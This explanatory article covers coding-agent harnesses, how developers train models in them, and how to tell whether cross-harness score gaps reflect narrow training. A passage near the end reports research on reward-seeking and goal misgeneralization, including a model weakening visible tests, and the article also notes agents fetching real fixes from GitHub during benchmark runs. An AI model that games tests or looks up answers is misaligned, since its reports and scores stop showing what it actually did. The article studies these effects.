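# What score gaps between coding harnesses reveal about how coding agents were trained

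## What a coding harness is and why a model may depend on one

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, opening files, running commands, editing code and checking the result. A model produces only text, so a second program, called the harness, has to turn that text into actions and report the results back to the model. Anthropic's glossary explains the distinction using its own products: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Many papers use the word "scaffold" instead of "harness".

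The same model can score several points higher on the same tasks in one harness than in another. Some developers train their models inside the harness they sell, and leaderboard readers often take a lower score in another developer's harness as proof of narrow training. To judge that inference, a reader needs to know what a harness gives a model and how much of it the model could memorize.

### One turn of the loop

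Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex harness runs the cycle. Codex first assembles a prompt containing instructions written for the particular model, a list of tool definitions, a description of what the sandbox permits, the working directory and finally the user's request. Each tool definition is a small schema that gives the tool's name, a description and the arguments with their types. The `shell` tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a timeout.

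The model continues this prompt with new text. If the text is an ordinary message, the work is over and control goes back to the user. If it is a tool call, say `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, the harness parses the call, runs the command, and appends both the call and its output to the prompt. Researchers call that output an observation. Then the harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and so on, sometimes for hundreds of calls. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the final message. Benchmark papers more often count one reply and its observation as a turn.)

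The model retains nothing between calls except what is in the prompt, so all its information about the repository comes through the harness. The harness, in turn, acts only on text it can parse, so a correct edit written in the wrong format changes no files.

### What varies from harness to harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of thirteen open-source ones. Most of the differences between harnesses that reach the model are in the system prompt, the tools and their schemas, the form of the observations, context management, and the control loop.

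The system prompt is the standing instruction at the top of the model's context. Pi, a small open-source harness, uses 30 to 40 lines. OpenCode, which works with models from many developers, stores nine base prompts and picks one by the model's name. Tool sets vary at least as much. Rombaut counted from zero to 37 tools that the model can call. Observations differ in what the harness adds to the raw output. OpenCode attaches error diagnostics to the result of every edit, so the model sees its syntax errors immediately, whereas in a bare shell it has to run something to find them.

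Context management covers what happens when the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process in one call. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. The control loop covers nearly everything else, including how many steps a run may take, whether tool calls run in parallel, and what happens when the model repeats itself. OpenCode asks the user for permission to continue after three identical tool calls in a row. Pi's developers deliberately left out such a check.

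Mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python around a shell, is at the simple extreme of coding harnesses, and Claude Code is near the complex one. The details of Claude Code below come from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and from Barbaste and colleagues, who worked from a circulated snapshot of its source, so the counts may have changed.

| Part | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One short template | A dozen or more named sections, plus the project's own instruction file |
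| Tools | A shell | 43 tools with typed arguments, only a core set of them present at the start |
| Observations | What the command printed | Tool results, plus notes from the harness, for example when a file changes on disk after the model has read it |
| Context management | None: the history grows until the window is full | Automatic summary near the limit |
| Control loop | A plain loop with limits on steps, cost and time | Parallel calls, subagents with their own context, permission checks |

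It is unclear how much the items in the right-hand column increase the number of tasks solved. Barbaste and colleagues point out that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on a standard set of bug fixes are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models and dates.

Mini-SWE-agent is the stripped-down counterpart of SWE-agent, which was built at Princeton. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a language model is a new kind of user and does better with an interface made for it. That interface included special ways to move around a repository, edit files and run tests. OpenHands is a larger open-source platform with a shell and several file-editing tools. It matters here mostly as a source of training data. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) lists four public collections of agent runs that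 come from OpenHands alone.

Terminus is a harness from the makers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its only tool is a live terminal session, to which the model sends keystrokes. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains that the makers needed a neutral harness, partly because Claude Code did not accept arbitrary models and partly because a lab like OpenAI may have tailored its agent to its own models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the current version, Terminus 2, in which the model replies with a JSON object that has fields for analysis, plan, commands and whether the task is complete.

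Claude Code and Codex are native harnesses, meaning that the model's developer also builds the harness. Other models can run in these harnesses if the requests are rerouted. For example, Terminal-Bench lists a score for GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in Claude Code.

Even two harnesses that offer only a shell can differ in important ways. In mini-SWE-agent, every command runs in a new subshell, so `cd src` does not affect the next command. Terminus keeps the same session open, so later commands run in the new directory.

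### One bug fix in three notations

Suppose a file called `stats.py` contains this:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)

def variance(xs):
    m = mean(xs)
    return sum((x - m) ** 2 for x in xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
```

The mean should divide by `len(xs)`. The last line is correct as it stands, because the sample variance does divide by one less than the number of values. So the fix touches one line. In Codex, the model writes it as a patch:

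```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: stats.py
@@ def mean(xs):
-    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
+    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
*** End Patch
```

Claude Code's edit tool takes an exact-string replacement, in which the old text must occur exactly once in the file. The names of the arguments vary between harnesses, but the call looks roughly like this:

```json
{"path": "stats.py",
 "old_text": "return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)",
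 "new_text": "return sum(xs) / len(xs)"}
```

In mini-SWE-agent there is only the shell, and the model would probably reach for the stream editor `sed`:

```
sed -i 's|sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)|sum(xs) / len(xs)|' stats.py
```

All three edits produce the same file, but each requires the model to get different things right. The patch must reproduce both the old line and the new one, with the marks in the first column and the indentation intact. For the replacement, the model must pick a fragment that appears only once in the file. The `sed` command needs a separator that does not occur in the text, so it uses vertical bars because the code contains a slash. Its `-i` flag also behaves differently on macOS, which mini-SWE-agent's default prompt has to explain.

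A model trained on one edit notation can fail when a harness requires another. If it has only ever written patches and sends one to mini-SWE-agent, the shell tries to run the first line as a command and prints an error. A capable model may well recover from that error on the next turn. A model trained on exact-string replacement can fail without getting an error. The replacement tool refuses to edit a fragment such as `(len(xs) - 1)` if it occurs twice, so the model tries again with more context. A `sed` command with the same fragment rewrites both lines and breaks the variance calculation without printing anything.

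*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a noisy failure on a large scale. The experiment changed a harness's tools while keeping its loop fixed. Models had either a full set (tools for reading, searching and editing files, plus a shell called bash) or bash as the only way to work on files. Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest of three Nvidia models tested, kept calling tools that had been removed. These calls ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Its average run shrank from 71 turns to 15, and its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%.

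Fan and colleagues attribute this to call patterns that the model learned in training, which seems right but incomplete. Nemotron-3 550B, from the same family, did no worse with bash alone (50.6%) than with the full set of tools (44.9%). If the larger model learned the same patterns, it could work without them. Some harness developers avoid the problem by giving different models different tools. OpenCode, for example, gives GPT models a Codex-style patch tool and other models a string-replacement tool.

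### How training can absorb the harness

Developers teach models this kind of work mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses trajectories, which are full records of a model's messages, tool calls and tool results during an attempt at a task. Training makes the recorded reply at each step more probable. Thangarajah and colleagues, for example, kept 576 Claude Code runs whose patches verifiably fixed the issue and split them into 36,259 single-turn examples. In agentic reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts in a harness, a test suite scores the final result of each attempt, and training makes the replies in successful attempts more probable.

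Either way, the model learns *p*(*a* | *s*, *h*), the probability of a reply *a* given the state of the task *s* and the harness *h*. Here *h* stands for the prompt, the tool definitions and the format of the results. If every trajectory comes from a single harness *h*₀, training only fits *p*(*a* | *s*, *h*₀).

Suppose one model follows the tool definitions in its prompt, while another ignores them and writes the call that has always worked. In *h*₀, the two produce identical text, so they get the same loss or reward, and training does not favor the first. If the edit tool is renamed, only the first model still works, because the second has learned the harness's notation as part of how to fix a bug.

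RL can entrench this further because the reward usually comes at the end and depends only on the outcome. An attempt full of calls that the harness cannot parse gets no reward. But a bad habit that the harness catches, like the lazy fragment above, adds only one turn, so training may never remove it.

The argument is limited because models are pretrained on a wide range of text, and often trained with other tools, before they train in a single harness. They therefore start with some ability to follow unfamiliar tool definitions. Training in one harness may make a model depend on it, but only experiments can show whether this happens, and to what degree.

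A model's "native" harness may differ from the one it was trained in, since a developer could train in a private harness and sell a different one. A neutral test harness may also be familiar to a model from training. Harbor's *Terminus-2*, part of the documentation for the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, describes how to turn successful Terminus 2 runs into SFT data and export the token probabilities and rewards that RL needs.

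### Two benchmarks and a question

Most of the evidence on harness gaps comes from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues that human annotators have checked. The agent gets the repository and the issue text and changes the code. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent never saw. The issue counts as resolved only if the tests for the fix now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The score, or resolve rate, is the share of issues resolved. Harnesses vary along with the models on the main leaderboard, so SWE-bench also has a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

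Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks, from compiling code and configuring systems to training small models. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the leaderboard reports a score for each pairing of model and harness because the harness can change the result.

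Scores don't carry over well between versions of Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 78.9% of the 89 tasks in version 2.1 and 21.1% of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Version 4.0 then dropped eight tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours. The benchmark's makers now change the first digit of the version number whenever old runs have to be repeated. A score gap between harnesses is therefore meaningful only if both were run on the same version.

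A model may also depend on a harness's tools for one benchmark but not another. When Fan and colleagues took the file tools away from Mistral Medium 3.5, its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. On Terminal-Bench, the same change raised its score from 37.1% to 43.8%, though with 89 tasks the rise could be due to chance.

The gaps that people argue about are usually smaller. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of about two points. Both models scored higher in their own developer's harness. The developers may have trained them in those harnesses, with gains that don't fully carry over to others, or Codex and Claude Code may simply be better harnesses for any model. If a model scores lower outside its developer's harness, what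 can that reveal about how it was trained?

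## What a gap would have to look like to count as evidence

Suppose model A solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks in its native harness and 62% in a third-party harness, a raw gap of 8 points. Now suppose model B, from an unrelated developer, scores 66% and 60% in the same two harnesses. B loses 6 points even though it was never trained in A's native harness, so most of A's loss probably has little to do with A's training, and only 2 points are left to explain.

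### Splitting a score into parts

The score of model *m* in harness *h* can be written as a sum:

*S*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, uses the same parts. *μ* is the average of all the scores. The model effect *α*ₘ is how far the model's average across harnesses lies above or below *μ*, and the harness effect *β*ₕ is how far the harness's average across models does. The interaction *γ*ₘₕ is what remains for that pair of model and harness, and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs. In the invented example, *μ* is 64.5, A's model effect is +1.5, the native harness's effect is +3.5, and the interaction is +0.5, which add up to A's score of 70.

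The native advantage of A is a difference of differences:

[*S*(A, native) − *S*(A, other)] − [*S*(B, native) − *S*(B, other)] = (70 − 62) − (66 − 60) = 2

The model effects cancel inside each bracket and the harness effects cancel between the brackets, leaving only interactions and noise. The leaderboard scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in the previous section can't be used for this subtraction because each model's native score comes from a different harness.

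The result depends on the reference model. If B's developer trained it on runs from the third-party harness, B will do unusually well there, so its own gap will shrink and A's native advantage will look too large. For example, a model trained on Terminus 2 runs would be a poor reference for a gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2. It is better to use several reference models and report how much the results vary.

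Most published figures on how much harnesses matter don't isolate the interaction between model and harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often affects scores as much as the model does, but it counts the harness effect and the interaction together. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a regression over many benchmarks and finds that the model matters more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differ by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087. The regression gives each harness a single coefficient, so a poor fit between one model and one harness becomes part of the error term.

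A model can fit one harness poorly even when the choice of harness has little effect overall. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Yet one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses.

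### Rival explanations and how to check them

Reference models rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the native harness is better for every model. They don't rule out the possibility that the developer tuned the harness to the model after training, by rewording prompts and tool descriptions until the model did well. That would produce a native advantage without any specialized training. One check is to run the model in a release of the native harness that predates the model. If the advantage remains, later tuning can't be the cause.

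Sometimes a score gap comes from faulty code connecting the harness to a model or a benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. To find faults like this, an evaluator can count the tool calls that the harness rejected, read a sample of them, and rerun with a corrected adapter or a more tolerant parser. Reading the calls matters because narrow training can also cause parser failures. The adapter is at fault if it garbled a correct call, but training is the more likely cause if the model called a tool that exists only in another harness, as Nemotron-3 30B did with file tools.

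The way timeouts are scored can reverse a result. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, twice per task in each of two harnesses: Anthropic's own agent kit (the native harness) and the vendor-neutral deepagents. The neutral harness was slower and hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 runs, compared with one run for the native harness. Arjmandi graded the patches as they stood at the time limit, and 11 of those 32 passed. The model therefore solved 50.0% in the neutral harness and 48.8% in the native one. An earlier version of the protocol would have counted every timeout as a failure, which would have lowered the neutral score to about 43% and produced a gap of roughly 6 points in favor of the native harness.

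Limits on single commands and replies work the same way. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs, mini-SWE-agent killed any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such cap. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent on the larger of two task sets. The lower scores went along with replies cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. This is a real interaction between model and harness, but a mundane one. Evaluators can check for all of these effects by recording how each run ended, including whether it filled the context window, and repeating the affected runs with generous limits.

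Differences between APIs are harder to notice. Liu and Han sent Claude's requests through Anthropic's native interface in every harness, but Claude Code could reach other developers' models only through a compatibility layer. If that layer degrades requests, it lowers only the other models' scores, and only in Claude Code, which makes Claude's advantage there look larger than it is. The model behind the API can also change. Arjmandi pinned DeepSeek's model to one hosting company so that no run would get a differently compressed copy. An evaluator should log the raw requests, fix the model version and reasoning effort, and send identical prompts through both the native interface and the compatibility layer.

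Finally, the developer may have tuned the pairing to the benchmark. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) observes that the harness behind a leaderboard entry is often undisclosed or chosen to get the best score for that entry. A gap that comes from such tuning should shrink on tasks that nobody could have tuned for. Arjmandi's suite was built to provide such tasks, with 179 from a company's private code and 77 contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. A harness that makes browsing easier would also gain an advantage if models can look up the solutions online. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the real fix from GitHub.

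### Which side adapted

If the 2 points remain after all of this, they are still an interaction, which is a property of the model and harness together. A may have learned the habits of its harness, but the four scores would be exactly the same if the harness's programmers had built it around habits that A already had. The fit may also be luck. On 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, although DeepSeek built neither harness.

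Comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training, can show whether training widened the gap. The evaluator runs the copies from before and after agentic training in both harnesses. Only the model changes, so any widening comes from training. The harness versions should predate the training run, since a harness tuned to the finished model would favor the later copy. The table shows how three different histories can lead to the same final scores of 70 and 62.

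| Before training (native / third-party) | Gain in native | Gain in third-party | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 / 44 | +18 | +18 | The model improved in general, and the gap was there already |
| 52 / 52 | +18 | +10 | Part of the improvement is tied to the native harness |
| 60 / 66 | +10 | −4 | Training made the model worse outside the native harness |

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on recorded runs from four harnesses, and tested it before and after training in those four and in a fifth left out of training. The estimated gains averaged less than a point in the training harnesses and were about zero in the fifth. Differences that small can't establish or rule out specialization. Le and colleagues also note that their diagnostics do not separate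 better problem-solving from adaptation to an interface.

Developers rarely release the checkpoints that the test needs. For most commercial models, outsiders therefore have to work with the final scores.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

It isn't obvious how to measure the size of a gap. Besides percentage points, one can take the ratio of the two scores, or the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a success rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). These three invented gaps come out in a different order on each scale:

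| Scores in the two harnesses | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 43% | 12 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 97% and 87% | 10 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 6% and 3% | 3 | 2.00 | 0.72 |

The first gap is the largest in points, the third is the largest by ratio, and the second is the largest in log-odds. Each scale is reasonable, depending on the question. Points are the right scale for a user who wants to know how many more bugs will get fixed. Log-odds account for how little room a model at 97% has left to gain.

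Choosing between percentage points and log-odds can change the sign of a native advantage. Suppose A scores 92% and 86% in two harnesses, while B scores 50% and 42%. In points, A's gap is 6 and B's is 8, so A's native advantage is −2. In log-odds, A's gap is 0.63 and B's is 0.32, so A's native advantage is positive.

The disagreement between percentage points, ratios and log-odds is worst near zero, where many small open models score. In Le and colleagues' tests, the average solve rate was 2.14% in the harness Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands. The gap is about seven points, but the OpenHands rate is more than four times as high, and the same shift in log-odds would lift a model from 50% to about 82%. Ratios and log-odds are also fragile at such low scores, because 3% on a benchmark of 100 tasks is only three solved tasks, and solving one more by luck changes the score by a third.

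The best protection is to choose reference models that score close to A, so that the scales roughly agree. Otherwise, it is safest to publish the counts and check whether the conclusion holds on more than one scale.

### How many tasks it takes

Both harnesses attempt the same tasks, so the gap depends only on the discordant ones, which the model solves in one harness and fails in the other. Let *n* be the number of tasks and *d* the share that are discordant. If the gap is small, its standard error is approximately √(*d*/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 20% of tasks discordant:

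- for 80 tasks, √(0.20/80) = 0.050, so the interval is about ±10 points
- for 500 tasks, √(0.20/500) = 0.020, so the interval is about ±4 points

Arjmandi's Opus comparison fits the formula well. Of about 160 pairs of runs, 17 succeeded only in the native harness and 19 only in the neutral one. The 95% interval for the gap was −10.0 to +7.5 points.

A native advantage is noisier because it combines the errors of two gaps. If those errors are independent and equal in size, the interval grows by a factor of √2, to about ±14 points for 80 tasks and ±5.5 for 500. An evaluator would need roughly 3,800 tasks, more than seven times the size of SWE-bench Verified, to distinguish the 2 points in the example from zero.

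Discordant tasks also appear when the harness stays the same. When Liu and Han reran models in the same harness, a median of 13% of the hard tasks changed outcome, the same share as when they swapped harnesses. Repeated runs average out this noise, but they can't make up for having too few tasks to support a claim about coding in general. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

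### From a gap to a verdict on training

A well-measured native advantage still has to be weighed as evidence. What counts is how much more often it would turn up after narrow training than after varied training. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds of narrow training after seeing the gap = odds before × *P*(gap | narrow) / *P*(gap | varied)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of narrowly trained models have a native advantage above 5 points, and so do 30% of other models. If a model has such an advantage, the ratio is 2, and a reader who saw a 50% chance that the model was narrowly trained should raise it to 67%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/70 and the reader should lower the chance to 36%, so neither result comes close to proof.

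The first probability is below 100% because a model trained narrowly may generalize well enough to show no gap. Nemotron-3 550B did at least as well with bash alone as with the full tool set, regardless of the call patterns in its training. Larger models may often generalize this way. The second probability is above zero because varied training can still leave a gap. A developer might use a dozen harnesses but do most of its training in the one it sells, or the third-party harness might do something that none of the dozen did. Any rival explanation that the evaluator failed to exclude also raises the second probability.

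Sampling error on a small benchmark also pushes the ratio towards 1, even when there are no other problems. If the true native advantage is zero, the formula above implies that a measured advantage above 5 points will appear about 24% of the time with 80 tasks and about 4% of the time with 500.

More specific observations can be stronger evidence than a score. If a model keeps calling a tool that only its native harness offers, even though the prompt lists other tools, training on varied harnesses is a much less plausible explanation.

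"Narrow" and "varied" here refer to structural variety, which is how much the training environments differ in prompts, tools, feedback, context handling and control flow. The number of tasks doesn't measure this, since a hundred thousand bug fixes in one harness still teach the model only how to act in that harness. The number of harnesses is also a poor measure, because variety of harnesses is only one part of structural variety. Ten harnesses wrapped around the same kind of Python bug, with the same kind of hidden test, leave the feedback almost unchanged. A single harness that renames its tools at random, rewords its prompt and sometimes cuts the history short may offer more variety than three well-known products. A model could move between harnesses without a drop in score and still have seen little variety in, say, how users respond to its work.

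### Failing at the interface or at the goal

A model that does badly in a new environment may be unable to act competently there, or it may act competently toward a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) makes this distinction. The researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin.

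Most suspected causes of a cross-harness gap are failures of skill. For example, a model that sends a Codex patch to a bare shell has the right edit in the wrong format. A gap could also come from a failure of goal. If training had rewarded a model whenever the visible tests passed, it might make correct tool calls in a new harness but use them to weaken those tests. Either failure lowers the score on hidden tests, so the score alone can't show which one occurred.

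Trajectories help somewhat. Rejected calls and exhausted step limits point to the interface. A smooth run that ends in a confident message and a wrong patch could come from a bad goal or an honest mistake. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to build tasks in which the intended goal and the suspected one require different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. A wrong goal that the model pursues equally in every harness produces no gap.

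More varied training might therefore fix the interface problem but leave the other problem in place, or even make it worse. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed amount of compute over more kinds of environment. Training then has less time to reinforce a trick that works in only one of them, but it still reinforces any habit that works in all of them. Reward-seeking, where a model works for whatever its grader rewards instead of the intended task, could be such a habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a trait that had no effect on reward still became more common because it was correlated with good actions. Whether RL makes a given model more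 reward-seeking has to be tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji compared checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL. The comparison did not reproduce the growth in reward-seeking that Apollo and OpenAI had measured in another model, but it also did not vary the training environments.

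## What developers say about the harnesses they train in

Outsiders rarely get the checkpoints that would show whether training widened a gap, but some developers publish which harnesses they trained in. These statements may describe the supervised data, the RL runs or only the tuning of the product. For example, OpenAI fits Codex to a model by giving that model its own prompt, which it could do even if the model had never trained in Codex.

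In 2026, detailed accounts of training harnesses came from the model developer Poolside, the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent. These accounts don't establish how OpenAI trains its Codex models, how Anthropic trains Claude, or how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trains its SWE models.

### Training in the harness that ships

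Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 with RL in what it calls "realistic Cursor sessions with the same tools and harness the deployed model uses". The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shadow deployment of the product's backend, a separate copy for training, in which tools with outside dependencies, such as semantic code search, behave as they do for customers. Cursor uses the copy both to prepare data and to run RL.

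Cursor deliberately makes its training harness differ from the product in a few places. It sometimes checks tool arguments more strictly than in production, to make the model's calls more precise, and removes some tools to make the model easier to steer. The tool set can therefore vary between training environments, which adds a little structural variety within a single harness.

Composer also learned to summarize its own work, which is part of the harness's job. When a task outgrows the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. RL applies the final reward to the whole chain, including the summaries, so the model learns which details to keep. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than compressing the history with a separate prompt. The skill may go unused in a harness that compresses the history some other way.

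Some of Composer's rewards concern Cursor's own features. For instance, the model loses reward if it creates a to-do list and leaves the items unfinished. Cursor adds further rewards when unwanted habits appear during RL. In one case, Composer came to do everything through the terminal, which nearly every harness has, instead of using its other tools. Training in a harness with many special tools therefore does not always make a model rely on them, and Composer's use of Cursor's other tools may owe as much to the extra rewards as to the time it spent in the harness.

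Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Poolside also runs RL in its own product, but its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data includes trajectories from other harnesses. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a large model, M.1, and a smaller one, XS.2, whose weights anyone can download. Poolside writes that "the harness driving RL rollouts is the same one we ship in production." Before RL, each model made up to three passes over about 40 billion tokens of SFT data. Poolside added 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent to this mix, about 3% of one pass. It preserved each harness's behaviors, including subagents, context compaction and reminders. Poolside reports that the added variety improved generalization in internal evaluations, but gives no figures.

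Poolside's reward also depends on the harness, because it directly penalizes bad tool calls. A solved task gets 1, a run that ends in a malformed tool call gets −0.1, and the tokens of any step with a failed tool call get an extra −0.05. Since the production harness determines which calls fail, the penalty probably trains the model to follow that harness's particular conventions as well as to be careful with tool calls in general.

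A chat template is the code that lays out messages, tool calls and results as one continuous text for the model. Poolside warns that performance can drop significantly if the template in production differs from the one in RL by a missing newline or a trailing space. During RL, its software therefore checks after every step that the production template reproduces the recorded text exactly. A third-party harness doesn't necessarily change the template, because it usually comes with the model or its API. But someone who hosts the model with a slightly wrong template could easily mistake the resulting drop in performance for overfitting to a harness.

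Poolside found a bug in vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, and contributed a fix. When a piece of streamed output contained more than one token, vLLM's parser could drop text at the boundary between the model's reasoning and its tool calls. The result looked exactly as if the model had misused its special tokens.

Poolside found in one of its own evaluations that training had made its model dependent on the interface. With early versions of the data mix, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning, or produced degenerate reasoning, when it had no tools. Poolside fixed this without adding another harness, by balancing the presence of tools and reasoning across the kinds of data.

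### Training across many harnesses

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a model trained in one fixed harness often learns "how to solve the task under that particular harness's interface conventions". The KwaiKAT team distinguishes three forms of this overfitting and varies its RL harnesses to counter each one.

| Overfitting | What the model depends on | What happens elsewhere | What KwaiKAT varies |
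|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One notation for tool calls | More calls fail to parse | Structured function calls, code blocks in text, tagged calls |
| Context structure | The order in which the harness assembles the history | Behavior degrades when the layout changes | Full history, sliding window, summaries, ways to truncate output |
| Control flow | The harness's cues to reflect or stop | The model fails to plan by itself | Anything from a plain loop to explicit planning and self-reflection |

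These forms should produce different failures in a test. Format overfitting causes rejected calls from the first turns on. Nemotron-3 30B, which called file tools that the harness didn't have, is a likely case. Context-structure overfitting may appear only late in a long run, once the harness begins to cut or summarize the history. A model with control-flow overfitting could make only valid calls and still stop too early, because it got no reminder to run the tests. KwaiKAT gives no failure rates for the three forms, so they are best read as hypotheses from people experienced in training such models.

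KwaiKAT sorts its RL harnesses into two classes, "white-box" and "black-box". Mini-SWE-agent is white-box. It runs a simple loop and leaves the trajectory whole, which gives a clean training signal. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw (a general-purpose assistant harness) are black-box. They often compress or rearrange the history, and they resemble what customers run.

The team also randomly rewrote tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates in its training data without changing what the tools do, and injected faults such as missing dependencies, truncated output and noisy logs. The tests check only the resulting code, so the same task can be used with many interfaces. KwaiKAT considers the number of harnesses less important than whether they differ in ways that help the model generalize, which is the idea behind structural variety.

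Even this training favors some interfaces over others. KwaiKAT studied failed runs to design rewards for good working habits, and one bad habit it identified was "overusing Bash instead of specialized code tools". Avoiding that habit makes sense in Claude Code, which has specialized tools, but is impossible in mini-SWE-agent, where Bash is the only tool.

Running other companies' products inside RL is awkward. A product harness exchanges text with the model, and when the training software converts that text back into tokens, they may differ from the ones the model generated. RL would then adjust the probability of tokens the model never produced. In runs of around 200 turns, KwaiKAT found mismatches in about 40% of samples and had to bypass the usual chat interface to eliminate them. Product harnesses also break a session into several pieces when they summarize the history or hand work to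 a subagent, which makes it harder to work out which piece was responsible for the result.

The MiMo team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi wanted the same variety but decided that production harnesses were a poor fit for RL. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the team objects that these harnesses wrap the loop in safeguards and multi-step workflows and steer the model with numerous instructions. Such steering could be a problem because a model that is always reminded to run the tests is less likely to learn when to run them. For RL, the team instead built "mini-harnesses" that all start from the same minimal loop, and configured them differently for coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. The system prompt, tools and context management can be swapped independently, which makes it easier to study one feature at a time. However, the mini-harnesses may all share some quirks of the common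 loop and lack complications that customers' harnesses have.

Academic-style papers also name their training harnesses. *ClawGym II* (2026) used RL to train one model in OpenClaw and Claude Code together, mixing both in every batch. *LEGO-RL* (2026) ran RL separately in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, starting from the same model each time. So a model trained in Claude Code may not come from Anthropic, and Claude Code is not a neutral test for that model.

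The evidence on Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is less direct. Le and colleagues cite the model's technical report as a case of varying harness configurations during training. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), a commentary, lists five harnesses that Moonshot's training environment swaps in: Kimi Code (Moonshot's own), Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. This list is second-hand, and the commentary gives no numbers for its claim that the swapping greatly improved generalization. The swapping probably took place during RL, which the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights as the main part of training after pretraining.

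Moonshot's training left K3 strongly dependent on having its earlier reasoning available. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026) explains that the model trained with all of that reasoning preserved in the history, and that the quality of its output "may become highly unstable" if a harness fails to send it back. The company recommends a harness with verified compatibility, such as Kimi Code.

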